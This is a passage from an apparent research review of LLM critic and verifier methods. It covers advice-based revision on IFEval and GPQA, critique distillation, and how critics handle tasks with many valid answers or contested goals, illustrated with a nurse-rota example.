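The IFEval gains are large, but even the worst advice produced about four-fifths of the gain over 16 attempts. Much of the benefit may come simply from the chance to revise. Asking the solver to revise without advice would test this, but Jin and colleagues don't report that comparison.

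The 16-attempt results on GPQA are also easy to misread because each question has four options, so random guessing would include the right one 99% of the time. Advice could raise this score just by making the solver's answers more varied, and a user without the answer key still wouldn't know which one to choose. On the first attempt, the gain was only 1.5 points. Advice that had spoiled an answer lowered the four-attempt score from 74.7% to 68.2%.

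Jin and colleagues then trained solvers to do without the advice. Their method, on-policy critique distillation, is on-policy self-distillation with the advice as the teacher's extra context instead of a reference solution. They keep a piece of advice only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. The second condition requires a way to check answers, so this training doesn't solve the problem of missing references either.

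Accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, with a smaller solver and critic, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but finished at 39.3%, a gain too small to be strong evidence of improvement.

### Problems with several acceptable answers

Some tasks have a reference solution, but it is only one of many good answers. Suppose three nurses must cover seven nights, one nurse per night, and nobody may work two nights in a row. There are 3 × 2⁶ = 192 valid rotas. A critic that compares answers with a single reference would reject the other 191.

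SCRIT's assumption that valid solutions share concepts still holds here, because every rota has to satisfy the same two rules. A list of those rules would be a better reference than a finished rota. The critic could check each night against the list, and its correction could keep the student's choices up to the first violation. Of the results above, IFEval is closest to this case, since many different responses can satisfy the same instructions and a program can check whether they do.

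The rota becomes harder to judge if it also has to be fair. Some people would give senior nurses the free weekends, and others would rotate the weekends. Suppose a verifier favours rotation in 60% of its judgements. A majority vote over 16 judgements would favour rotation 72% of the time, favour seniority 14% of the time, and otherwise tie. Training on the majority verdict would usually teach the critic that the seniority rule is an error. *ScalePRM* reports tests only on mathematics and suggests that new domains would need only more compute, but more votes would make this problem worse. Using the 60–40 split as the training target would at least preserve the disagreement.

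uPRM's score may have a similar bias, because it depends on what a language model finds plausible, and that probably favours conventional choices.

A critic can still be useful when people disagree about the goal. If a student writes that senior nurses should have the free weekends, the critic can check whether the rota gives them those weekends and leave the choice of rule to the hospital.
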